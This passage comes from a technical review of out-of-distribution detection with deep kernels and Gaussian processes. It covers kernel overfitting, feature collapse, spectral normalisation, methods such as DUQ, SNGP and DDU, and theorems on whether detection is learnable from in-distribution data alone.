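It works well in the reported tests all the same. Ordinary DKL had a test log-likelihood of about −550 on Boston, while the guided version came close to the best of the compared methods there and on two other small datasets. With 50 to 800 CIFAR-10 images, it was best or nearly best at every size. On the full image datasets the improvement was modest:

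| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log-likelihood | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKL | 95.45% | −0.19 | 77.90% | −0.94 |
| DUE | 95.48% | −0.19 | 76.39% | −0.98 |
| Guided DKL | 95.67% | −0.17 | 78.36% | −0.89 |

The guided model's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap on CIFAR-10 of about 1 percentage point, compared with 3 for DKL and DUE. Severe overfitting seems to occur mainly on small datasets, and guidance helps less when overfitting is less severe.

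### Features shared across tasks

Meta-learning reduces overfitting by training the network on many related tasks. Drug discovery suits this approach because chemists have thousands of small datasets, each recording how some molecules act on one protein. A deep kernel trained separately on each dataset would overfit. An earlier method, deep kernel transfer, instead fits one kernel to all the datasets, but this assumes every task has the same noise level and lengthscale, which may cause underfitting.

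Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, divide the parameters between the two levels. All tasks share the network's weights w, while each task gets its own GP parameters θ, such as noise and lengthscale:

θ*(w) = the θ that maximises the marginal likelihood on the task's training molecules,

w* = the w that gives the best average prediction of each task's held-out molecules, using θ*(w).

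The marginal likelihood therefore sets only a handful of parameters, and it works well with so few. The weights must work across thousands of tasks, so they cannot adapt to the chance features of any one task. Since θ* changes with w, the gradient must include that change, which the researchers compute exactly from the second derivatives of the marginal likelihood.

They trained on 4,938 tasks and tested on 157 others, with between 16 and 256 labelled molecules per task. Their method beat deep kernel transfer at classifying molecules as active or inactive, whatever the number of labelled molecules. Its advantage in predicting the strength of the activity was statistically significant with 64 molecules or more. Adjusting the GP parameters of a kernel after training it by deep kernel transfer did not help, so the training of the network's features has to account for that adjustment.

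An image classifier is usually trained on one large labelled dataset, not a collection of related tasks, so this remedy does not carry over directly to most of the detectors discussed here. Chen and colleagues did test their features on molecules from outside the original collection, and the features gave the best predictions on three of four design problems. But the GP in those tests received labelled molecules from the new domain, whereas an OOD detector has to recognise unfamiliar inputs before anyone has labelled examples like them.

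### Overfitted predictions and damaged OOD scores

Nearly all of this evidence concerns predictions for ID data. The main experiments for the 2021 critique, the conditional objective, guided learning and meta-learning measured prediction error, accuracy, likelihood or calibration, not how well a score separates ID inputs from OOD ones. Ober's thesis includes an OOD detection test on CIFAR-10, but it accompanies a chapter on a different kind of Bayesian model.

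The closest measurement in the 2021 paper is the log-likelihood of test images that the model misclassified, which is very low when the model is confident in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, joint fine-tuning scored −5.24 with batches of 100 and −6.63 with batches of 500. The frozen network with a GP scored −5.10 and −4.73 respectively. Guessing all ten classes with equal probability would give −2.30, so every version was overconfident when wrong. However, these images belong to the classes the model was trained on, and a model can be overconfident on them without being overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as house numbers.

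Overfitting can make a GP's held-out likelihood much worse without changing how its variance ranks familiar and OOD inputs. Suppose a noise-free GP with a signal variance of 1 has one training point. A familiar input has a correlation ρ of 0.9 with that point and an OOD input has a correlation of 0.1, so their predictive variances, 1 − ρ², are 0.19 and 0.99. An overfitted kernel might raise the correlations to 0.999 and 0.99, which lowers the variances to about 0.002 and 0.02. The predictions are then far too confident, but the OOD input still ranks higher.

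Conversely, if the kernel gives both inputs a correlation of 0.999, the detector cannot use variance to distinguish them, even if the predictions for ID test data are accurate and well calibrated. A remedy that improves the test log-likelihood may therefore not improve detection.

Some of the studies described earlier measured detection with kernels fitted by the ELBO. Van Amersfoort and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues reported AUROC for jointly trained deep kernels, and Fang and colleagues reported FPR95 for a kernel fitted on frozen features. None of these tests isolates the effect of batch size, weight averaging, a conditional objective, guidance or meta-learning on the OOD score. The 2021 critique applies least to the fit by Fang and colleagues, because it adjusted at most a few thousand kernel parameters on more than a million labelled images, and training could not change the frozen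 features to increase their correlation.

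## Whether a learned kernel keeps unfamiliar inputs apart

A deep kernel can classify familiar inputs accurately and still be useless as a detector if its feature extractor maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this problem feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

A GP with a single training point shows the damage. Let the kernel be Gaussian with a signal variance of 1 and γ = 0.5, and let the noise variance be 0.01. The predictive variance at a new input is then

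v = 1 − k²/1.01,

where k is the new input's similarity to the training point.

| Squared distance between features | Similarity k | Variance v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.9999 |

If the network maps an OOD input exactly onto the training feature, the input gets a variance of about 0.01, the same as the training point, and no choice of γ changes this (first row). If the network had kept the input at a squared distance of 9, its variance would be almost 1. When the network maps the input close to the training feature but not onto it (second row), raising γ to 50 would lift the variance to 0.64. It would do the same for any ID test input at that distance, so it helps only if ID inputs lie closer to the training feature.

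### Why good accuracy can hide the problem

In the 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a classification task with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from an occasional random flip. The best possible classifier ignores x₂, so it is as confident at (1, 1000) as at (1, 0), although x₂ never came near 1000 in training.

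Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ measures. It should if x₂ is a medical measurement and 1000 is wildly abnormal, but probably not if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the classification loss does not favour keeping x₂ when it matters.

Neither accuracy on ID data nor log-likelihood on ID test data can reveal the loss of x₂. The paper that introduced DUE, the constrained deep kernel described earlier, gives an example with photographs. In it, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two older deep kernels on CIFAR-10, with and without a constraint on the network, and tested them against the house numbers of SVHN. The two were Wilson and colleagues' 2016 model and GPDNN, which Bradshaw and colleagues proposed in 2017.

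| Deep kernel | Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | VGG-19, unconstrained | 93.6% | 49.8% |
| 2016 model | Wide ResNet, constrained | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| GPDNN | VGG-19, unconstrained | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| GPDNN | Wide ResNet, constrained | 95.6% | 95.8% |

The unconstrained 2016 model classifies CIFAR-10 images well but detects house numbers no better than chance. Feature collapse would explain this, but the table doesn't prove it, because the models differ in network as well as constraint, and VGG-19 is an older design without residual connections. The 49.8% figure also has an error of only 0.1 points, which is oddly stable. Nearly identical scores for every image would also produce that result.

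The DUE paper attributes feature collapse to the training objective. The objective's complexity term improves when training points become more correlated, the tendency disputed in the previous section, and a network can achieve this by moving its features closer together. But that term includes only training inputs, so while it can shrink the region their features occupy, where an unfamiliar input lands depends on how the network extends its mapping beyond them. In a two-dimensional example, the unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both classes landed on top of one of them.

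### A condition on distances

The usual remedy is to require that the network roughly preserve distances. For some constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ and every pair of inputs,

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound makes the features smooth, so a small change in the input cannot change them much. The lower bound prevents collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. Smoothness alone is not enough, because a constant function satisfies the upper bound but gives every input the same features.

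How much protection the lower bound gives depends on the size of L₁. In the single-point example, an input at distance d from the training input has a variance of at least

1 − exp(−2γL₁²d²)/1.01.

With γ = 0.5 and d = 3, this is 0.90 for L₁ = 0.5 but only 0.095 for L₁ = 0.1, so a network can satisfy the condition and still come close to collapse.

### Penalising the gradient

DUQ, the method in the 2020 paper, encourages both bounds with a penalty added to the training loss. The network compares its features with one centre e_c per class, using a Gaussian kernel:

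K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

W_c is a learned matrix for class c, n is the length of the centre and σ is a lengthscale set by hand. Training raises the similarity to the correct centre and lowers it to the others, and each centre follows a moving average of its class's features. The detector scores an input by its highest similarity to any centre. The penalty is

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²,

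where the gradient measures how fast the summed similarities change as the input changes. It discourages gradients longer than 1, and also shorter ones, which would mean that the output ignores the input. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, a one-sided version that discouraged only long gradients left the model confident in regions far from the data, much as with no penalty.

Even the two-sided penalty constrains only the gradient's length at each training input. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere and incurs no penalty, yet it gives (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does nothing in directions perpendicular to the gradient and that collapse remains mathematically possible. They call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

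The penalty also slowed training, raising the time per epoch from 27 to 103 seconds. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network, and suggests that the penalty may be the cause. In the same paper, after careful tuning and with spectral normalisation in place of the penalty, DUQ reached an AUROC of 88.7 ± 6.3% against SVHN, while a later method, DDU, reached 89.6 ± 1.6%. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty in DUQ with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction.

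### Residual connections and spectral normalisation

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, took another route, which DUE and DDU later adopted. It relies on residual blocks, the building blocks of networks such as ResNet, which add a correction g to their own input:

h(x) = x + g(x).

If g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, it can cancel at most that share of the distance. So

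(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

The factors multiply from block to block. After B blocks, L₁ = (1 − α)ᴮ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᴮ.

Spectral normalisation keeps α small by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, the algorithm estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the matrix down so that its norm is c. This takes little time and avoids the extra gradient computation.

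The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. The next table assumes 12 blocks, as in the 28-layer Wide ResNet that these studies often use. The last column gives the lowest variance that the bound allows for an input at distance 3 in the single-point example.

| α | L₁ | L₂ | Guaranteed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.069 | 8.9 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 0.0099 |
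| 1 | 0 | 4,096 | 0.0099 |

At α = 0.5, the variance already matches that of a completely collapsed input to four decimal places, so the guarantee is useless. These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve distances far better, but that protection would come from how the network happens to train rather than from the bound.

In practice, the limit is looser than the theory requires. DUE sets c = 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. A block could then learn g(x) = −x, which has α = 1, and map every input to zero. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features during training, can also stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found stretching factors of up to about 12 in ordinary trained networks, so DUE limits these layers too, whereas SNGP (Liu and colleagues) limits only the convolutions. For larger convolutions, DUE's estimate of the spectral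 norm can be too low, so the true value can exceed the limit.

A more basic obstacle is that image classifiers reduce the dimension of their inputs. The Wide ResNet reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. Any continuous function that does this must give the same features to some inputs that are far apart, so L₁ cannot be positive for all possible images. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can nearly preserve distances after a large reduction in dimension. That is possible on a restricted set of inputs, such as natural photographs, but an OOD input may not belong to that set. The DUE paper also lists downsampling as a limitation because it breaks the condition.

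Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, cite an analysis by Smith and colleagues from the same year to support the view that spectral normalisation leads to bi-Lipschitz networks. The software library *probly* (2026), which implements both DUQ and DDU, uses the safer description "approximately bi-Lipschitz" for the resulting feature map.

### Detection with and without the constraint

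A method can be useful even if its guarantee is weak, so the ablations matter more than the bounds. Setting λ to zero in DUQ removes only the penalty. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 86.1% without the penalty and 92.7% with it. An ordinary softmax classifier with the same architecture scored 90.6%, so without the penalty, the kernel output made detection worse. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

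The gain did not carry over to an easier task. With FashionMNIST as ID data and MNIST as OOD data, the AUROC rose from 94.8% to 95.5% at λ = 0.05 and then fell to 93.2% at λ = 0.5, the value that worked for CIFAR-10. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that a network trained on CIFAR-10 is more likely to discard differences between inputs because the images within each class are so varied.

SNGP offers a cleaner test because Liu and colleagues separately removed each of its two parts, spectral normalisation and a GP output layer. The output layer approximates a Gaussian kernel with 1,024 random Fourier features and a fixed lengthscale of 1, so the network has to adapt its learned features to the kernel. Training fits the output weights by gradient descent, and a final pass over the data computes their uncertainty.

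The image results are given as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which, unlike AUROC, depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test. The last row gives AUROC on the CLINC150 requests, with the language model BERT as the network. All figures are percentages.

| ID data | OOD data | Neither part | Normalisation only | GP only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 78.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 99.0 |
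| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.5 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 88.2 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| CLINC150 | Requests outside all intents | 89.7 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

Adding normalisation to the GP improves detection in every row, by between 1.4 and 5.5 points. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, neither part helps on its own, but together they add 4 to 6 points. This fits the theory that detection depends on both a network that preserves distances between inputs and an output layer that uses them. The reported errors are mostly about one point, so the smallest gain is uncertain. The 78.1% in the first row is a poor baseline because every other method in that comparison reaches at least 96%.

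DUE replaced SNGP's random features with inducing points. In the DUE paper, this raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 94.0% to 95.8%. The 2016 model did equally well with the same constrained network as DUE, at 95.9%, but took twice as long to train.

### A density in place of the Gaussian process

If the constrained features do most of the work, a simpler score might do as well as a GP. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with DDU:

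1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Compute the penultimate features of the training images.
3. For each class c, calculate the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of its features, and its share π_c of the training data.
4. Score a new input by the log density of its features,

S(x) = log Σ_c π_c N(h(x); μ_c, Σ_c).

DDU resembles the Mahalanobis detector, except that each class has its own covariance. It has no GP, γ or marginal likelihood. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 runs, in percent. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small ImageNet photographs.

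| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 81.5 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 | not given |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 78.9 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 83.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 83.0 |

The results are discouraging for learning a kernel. DDU, which computes a few averages after ordinary training, beats DUQ and SNGP, which build a kernel into the network, in every column, though its lead over SNGP on CIFAR-100 images is only 0.2 points. DUQ does worse than plain softmax entropy on all three of its tests.

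However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the GP, because the score changes too. Mukhoti and colleagues scored SNGP by its predictive entropy, which is high for ambiguous ID images as well as unfamiliar ones. DUQ has a similar weakness. An ambiguous digit lands between two class centres, and because the Gaussian kernel falls off exponentially, its kernel value is low for both. DDU measures ambiguity with the softmax output and uses the density only for unfamiliarity. It would be fairer to compare that density with a GP variance computed on the same features.

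*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, recommends treating distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important.

DDU depends on its features as much as a GP does. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and additional ambiguous digits, and used FashionMNIST as OOD data. The densities of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped with two older networks, LeNet and VGG-16, but not with a normalised ResNet-18. As in the DUE paper, the architecture changed along with the normalisation, so residual connections alone might account for some of the improvement.

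Estimating the density also requires enough data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, fewer than the Wide ResNet's 640 features, so the raw covariance matrix of a class has no inverse and the formula requires regularisation. A kernel score avoids this problem.

### How far the results depend on the set-up

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats a broader objection that Postels and colleagues raised in 2022, that the reliability of these single-network methods is sensitive to architecture and training choices. The survey adds that, unlike ensembles, such methods cannot represent several competing explanations of the data.

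The original papers contain evidence for this sensitivity. Three of them report AUROC for the same task, CIFAR-10 against SVHN:

| Paper | Network | Softmax | DUQ | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ (2020) | ResNet-18 | 90.6 | 92.7 | not tested |
| DUE (2021) | Wide ResNet | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| DDU (2021) | Wide ResNet | 94.4 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

The softmax baseline's score varies by almost four points across the papers, which is more than DUQ's or SNGP's lead over it in any of them. DUQ and SNGP beat the baseline in the DUE paper and lose to it in the DDU paper, even though both use a 28-layer Wide ResNet. Small differences in training are enough to reverse the order. A gain of one or two points over softmax on this task is therefore weak evidence for a method, and the same caution applies to some extent to DUE's lead of 2.6 points.

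This problem affects the SNGP ablation less because its versions share a network and training procedure. The ablation also covers a language task. But the SNGP and DUQ ablations both come from the methods' designers, who had a strong incentive to tune the full versions well.

### Which distances are worth preserving

Constraining feature distances to follow pixel distances seems to bring back the problem that deep kernels were meant to solve. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes many values but nothing important, while a scratch on a screw is important but changes few values. A strict lower bound forces the network to keep the shifted copies apart, and a strict upper bound prevents it from moving the scratched screw far from an intact one.

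Liu and colleagues reply that the condition usually preserves a meaningful distance rather than pixel distance. The upper bound stops the features from changing too much when pixels change in meaningless ways, and the lower bound stops them from changing too little when the change is meaningful. But the argument for spectral normalisation uses Euclidean distance, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change, so it doesn't show that the network will preserve the meaningful ones and suppress the others. The bounds in a real network are so loose that it could preserve or suppress either kind, depending on how classification training shapes it.

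Liu and colleagues' formal definition of "distance awareness" has a related flaw. It requires a model's uncertainty to rise with the average squared distance between a new input and the training data. With training points at 0 and 4, that average is 4 at the midpoint and 8 at either training point. A model that met the definition would therefore be more certain in the empty gap than at the training points. The GP that the paper offers as a good example does the opposite, so it fails the definition. They evidently want low uncertainty near some of the training data, which the GP provides.

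Bayesian inference does not restore lost distances either. Henning and colleagues showed in 2021 that the kernels of infinitely wide networks need not correlate with distances between inputs, and argued that neither these networks nor finite ones sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are reliable for OOD detection. The same concern applies to two remedies for overfitting from the previous section, guidance from an infinitely wide network and averaging over sampled weights, which can improve calibration on ID data without keeping unfamiliar inputs apart.

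### Gaussian process layers for brain scans

*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Popescu, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same theory but puts GPs inside the network instead of only at the end. The model had to label the tissue in brain scans and detect scans with abnormalities, such as tumours, that were absent from training.

Each of their layers has two parts. The first is a convolution with constrained filters, so that inputs close together before the layer stay close after it. The second replaces the usual activation function with a GP that takes a distribution as its input. It measures the distance between two distributions by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which for one-dimensional normal distributions is

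W² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the means and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations.

A kernel on the Wasserstein distance lets uncertainty from one layer affect the next. Suppose that an early layer gives a healthy scan and a tumour the same mean, but standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. An ordinary kernel on the means would treat them as identical. With γ = 0.5, a Gaussian kernel on the Wasserstein distance gives them a similarity of 0.67, so later layers can still tell them apart. If the early layer also gives them the same standard deviation, later layers can't distinguish them. The constraint on the filters doesn't prevent this, because it sets only an upper bound on distances, so different inputs can still be mapped to the same output.

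Popescu and colleagues report that the network came close to the accuracy of U-Net, a standard segmentation network, which earlier stacks of GPs had not done. They also report that it detected abnormal scans better than earlier Bayesian networks and methods that learn to reconstruct healthy brains. These results are useful because most of the others come from benchmarks of small photographs. However, they reflect the whole design and cannot be credited to distance preservation alone.

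### A claim that feature collapse helps

The extended KPCA paper's apparent contradiction of all this comes from an incorrect citation. Fang and colleagues justify using penultimate features partly by "prior findings that penultimate-layer feature collapse can aid OoD detection", and cite the 2020 DUQ paper. That paper says that collapse can benefit accuracy but "hurts our ability to perform out of distribution detection", and it introduces the gradient penalty for that reason.

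Fang and colleagues may have meant a different kind of collapse, in which the network draws the ID images of each class into a tight cluster and leaves OOD images outside. This makes detection easier, whereas feature collapse, as the DUQ paper defines it, puts OOD inputs inside the clusters. The same training can cause both, because a network that learns to ignore differences within a class may also ignore the differences between that class and OOD inputs.

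Their measurements support the choice of layer, since their detector worked far better on features from the last block than on those from earlier blocks. The network was frozen and had no added distance constraint, so useful separation can survive ordinary training. But they did not measure how tightly the features cluster or where the missed OOD images lie. Some of these images may have collapsed onto ID features, and no kernel on those features could then separate them. A better kernel might still separate the others.

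## Whether in-distribution data alone can select the kernel

A user with no OOD examples has to choose the kernel from ID data, whether by using a rule to set its width, maximizing a marginal likelihood or minimizing a network's training loss. No such choice can be right for all possible OOD inputs, but a detector only has to work for the ones it is likely to receive.

### Two deployments with the same training data

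Suppose that two teams train detectors on exactly the same data. Each input has two independent features, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Team A will meet OOD inputs whose first feature averages 3 instead of 0. Team B will meet OOD inputs whose second feature averages 3. With plenty of training data, a kernel density with one lengthscale per feature ranks inputs in the same order as

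S(x) = −x₁²/(1 + ℓ₁²) − x₂²/(1 + ℓ₂²).

A very long lengthscale therefore removes a feature from the comparison. The FPR95 values, in percent, are:

| Kernel compares | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 14.9 | 95.0 |
| Second feature only | 95.0 | 14.9 |
| Both features equally | 22.9 | 22.9 |

Any rule that uses only the training data must give both teams the same kernel, so at least one team doesn't get the kernel that works best for it. More training data doesn't help, and neither do class labels, because the teams share those too.

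Equal lengthscales are a decent compromise here, but they get worse as the number of features grows. With 100 features and the same shift in only one, they give an FPR95 of about 84%, while a kernel that compares only the shifted feature still gives 14.9%.

The same conflict appears in real results. The RFF and Nyström versions of the KPCA detector by Kun Fang and colleagues learn from the same training images, yet on the contrastively trained ResNet50 they do best on different OOD sets (FPR95 in percent):

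| Version | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFF | 23.61 | 41.07 | 53.52 | 10.23 |
| Nyström | 6.88 | 19.22 | 29.79 | 24.49 |

RFF is the better choice if the expected out-of-distribution images are close-up photographs of textures, and Nyström is better if they show plants, animals or scenes. The training images don't indicate which kind to expect.

### How a Gaussian process's kernel defines the unfamiliar

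Deriving GP variance from Bayesian inference rather than a rule of thumb does not by itself avoid the problem. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayesian inference has no built-in connection to OOD detection. In their example, a model has only two possible functions, which disagree at every input. Once the training data rule out one of them, the model has no uncertainty about its prediction for any input, however different from the training data.

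The kernel determines whether the variance reflects the density of the training inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, the variance is a constant minus a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training points. That sum resembles a kernel density estimate, so the variance is high where training inputs are sparse. D'Angelo and Henning warn that the density estimate probably becomes much worse in high dimensions. For an infinitely wide network with the common ReLU activation, the resemblance fails even in low dimensions, because the variance before any data is seen depends on the input and the kernel does not necessarily track distance. When D'Angelo and Henning trained such a model on pairs of MNIST digits, one ID test digit had much higher uncertainty than a FashionMNIST image.

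Their clearest example compares two kernels on one-dimensional data with a repeating pattern. One is the Gaussian kernel and the other is periodic:

k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p) / ℓ²),

where p is the period. Two inputs exactly one period apart, or a thousand periods apart, have a similarity of 1.

| Kernel | Log marginal likelihood | Test error | Does uncertainty rise away from the data? |
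|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −27.6 | 0.029 | Yes |
| Periodic | −23.5 | 0.014 | No |

The marginal likelihood favours the periodic kernel by a factor of about 58. The periodic kernel also has a lower average test error, though the error varies a lot between runs. But if the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the period is 1, the periodic kernel gives an input at 100.3 exactly the same variance as one at 0.3, so the detector accepts it as in-distribution.

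Whether this is a mistake depends on the definition of OOD. D'Angelo and Henning count an input as OOD if it is unlikely under the training distribution or outside its support (the region where the distribution can produce inputs), so 100.3 is clearly OOD. Under the looser definition by Yang and colleagues, whether 100.3 is OOD depends on whether the model can generalise to it. If the pattern continues that far, the prediction is good and the detector is right to accept the input. If the pattern stops at 1, the detector misses a serious failure. The training data are the same in both cases, so the marginal likelihood selects the periodic kernel either way.

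### What learning theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, turned this kind of argument into theorems. (The first author is Zhen Fang, not Kun Fang of the KPCA detector.) They call a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD, a domain. A learning algorithm A receives n labelled ID examples S and no OOD examples. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if one algorithm satisfies

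E[R(A(S)) − inf_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the set, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. R is the average loss on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and the infimum is the lowest loss that any detector h in the chosen family can reach. The algorithm therefore has to approach the best available detector, however good or bad that is, and at a rate that holds for all the domains together.

If the set contains every possible domain, detection is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The reason is overlap between ID and OOD inputs. Let α be the share of OOD inputs in the mixture. Zhen Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

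inf_h R^α(h) = (1 − α) inf_h R_in(h) + α inf_h R_out(h).

Suppose there is one ID class, the ID and OOD distributions are identical, and each wrong decision has a loss of 1. Accepting everything makes the ID loss zero and rejecting everything makes the OOD loss zero, so the right side is zero. But with α = 0.5, every detector is wrong half the time, so the left side is 0.5. The best decision depends on α, which the training data don't contain.

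AUROC doesn't depend on α, but switching to it doesn't remove the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, proves that no algorithm can learn to maximise AUROC for all domains if the family contains two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Varying γ is enough to create such a family, as in the earlier example with training points at 0 and 4.

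For example, suppose each ID input is equally likely to be either of two values, a or b. In one deployment every OOD input equals a, and in another every OOD input equals b. A score that ranks b above a has an AUROC of 75% in the first deployment and 25% in the second. Reversing the ranking swaps these figures, and scoring a and b equally gives 50% in both deployments.

Even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, detection is not learnable for many families of detectors. Zhen Fang and colleagues show this for families that have finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and include a detector that accepts infinitely many inputs. VC dimension is a standard measure of complexity, and in ordinary classification a finite value is usually enough to guarantee learning. For detectors built from fully connected networks, learning is possible under this no-overlap condition only if the number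 of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that requirement, but the CIFAR-10 format alone allows about 10^7,398 images, so the guarantee has little practical value.

The AUROC version of this theorem applies to families that can rank any chosen input below all others. Some neural networks can do this, but a kernel density whose only adjustable parameter is γ can't, because no value of γ ranks a training point at 0 below an input at 100. The theorem is therefore more relevant to very flexible scores than to fitting a single width, although the earlier result for all domains covers both.

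### Assumptions that make detection possible

These worst-case results show that no single method works for every domain, but they don't show that a particular detector fails on photographs. Zhen Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable when the set of domains is small enough.

In one such case, the number of possible ID distributions is finite, as when researchers work with a few standard datasets. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, the family must contain a single detector that is nearly the best possible both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them.

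This condition shows when two deployments really conflict. Suppose that both features of every ID input lie between −1 and 1. OOD inputs have a first feature of 3 in one deployment and a second feature of 3 in the other, while their remaining feature looks normal. If every detector in the family checks only one feature, no single detector works for both deployments, but adding a detector that checks both features removes the conflict because it is perfect in each deployment. When the shift is unknown, it may therefore be sensible to use a less specialised kernel, provided that it doesn't lose too much accuracy to irrelevant features.

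Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the number of training examples needed differ from domain to domain. They also drop all limits on the detector family. Even so, a lack of overlap is not enough by itself, because infinitely many domains are consistent with any finite sample. Further assumptions can make detection learnable:

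| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable if the sample size may vary by domain? | Learnable with one sample size for all domains? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| ID and OOD inputs are more than τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has bounded size |
| ID or OOD density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has bounded size |
| ID region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| ID region is convex and ID data have a density | Yes | No |

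For several of these cases, they use the same procedure, which accepts an input only if the assumptions and the training data together rule out that it is OOD. With a minimum gap of τ, the procedure accepts every input within τ of a training point, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector. If the ID region is assumed to be convex, it accepts every input in the convex hull of the training points.

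For training points at 0 and 4, the two assumptions can give opposite answers. With a gap of τ = 1, the detector accepts 4.5 and flags 2, while under convexity it accepts 2 and flags 4.5. With a gap of τ = 2.5, it accepts both. The width of a Gaussian kernel plays a similar role to τ, since it sets how far an input can be from a training point and still count as familiar.

The gap assumption describes far OOD inputs, which are the easiest to detect. Zhen Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour detector by Sun and colleagues is consistent in this case if the inputs form a closed, bounded set and the ID classification task is learnable. They leave near OOD as an open question because some near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID ones.

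### Where the assumptions come from

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. Labels and pre-trained features can build such properties into a kernel without OOD examples.

Class labels show which differences matter within the ID data. If dogs and cats differ in shape, an unfamiliar animal may well differ from both in shape too. A kernel fitted to the labels becomes sensitive to shape, which helps with semantic shift. In the two-team example, labels that depend on the first feature would favour a short lengthscale for it, which would help Team A and hurt Team B. The two-deployments argument still applies, since Zhen Fang and colleagues include labels in the training data. But labels help when new classes differ from the known ones in the same ways that the known classes differ from each other. The gain that Kun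 Fang and colleagues got from fitting their kernel to ImageNet labels suggests that this condition holds at least roughly on their four OOD sets.

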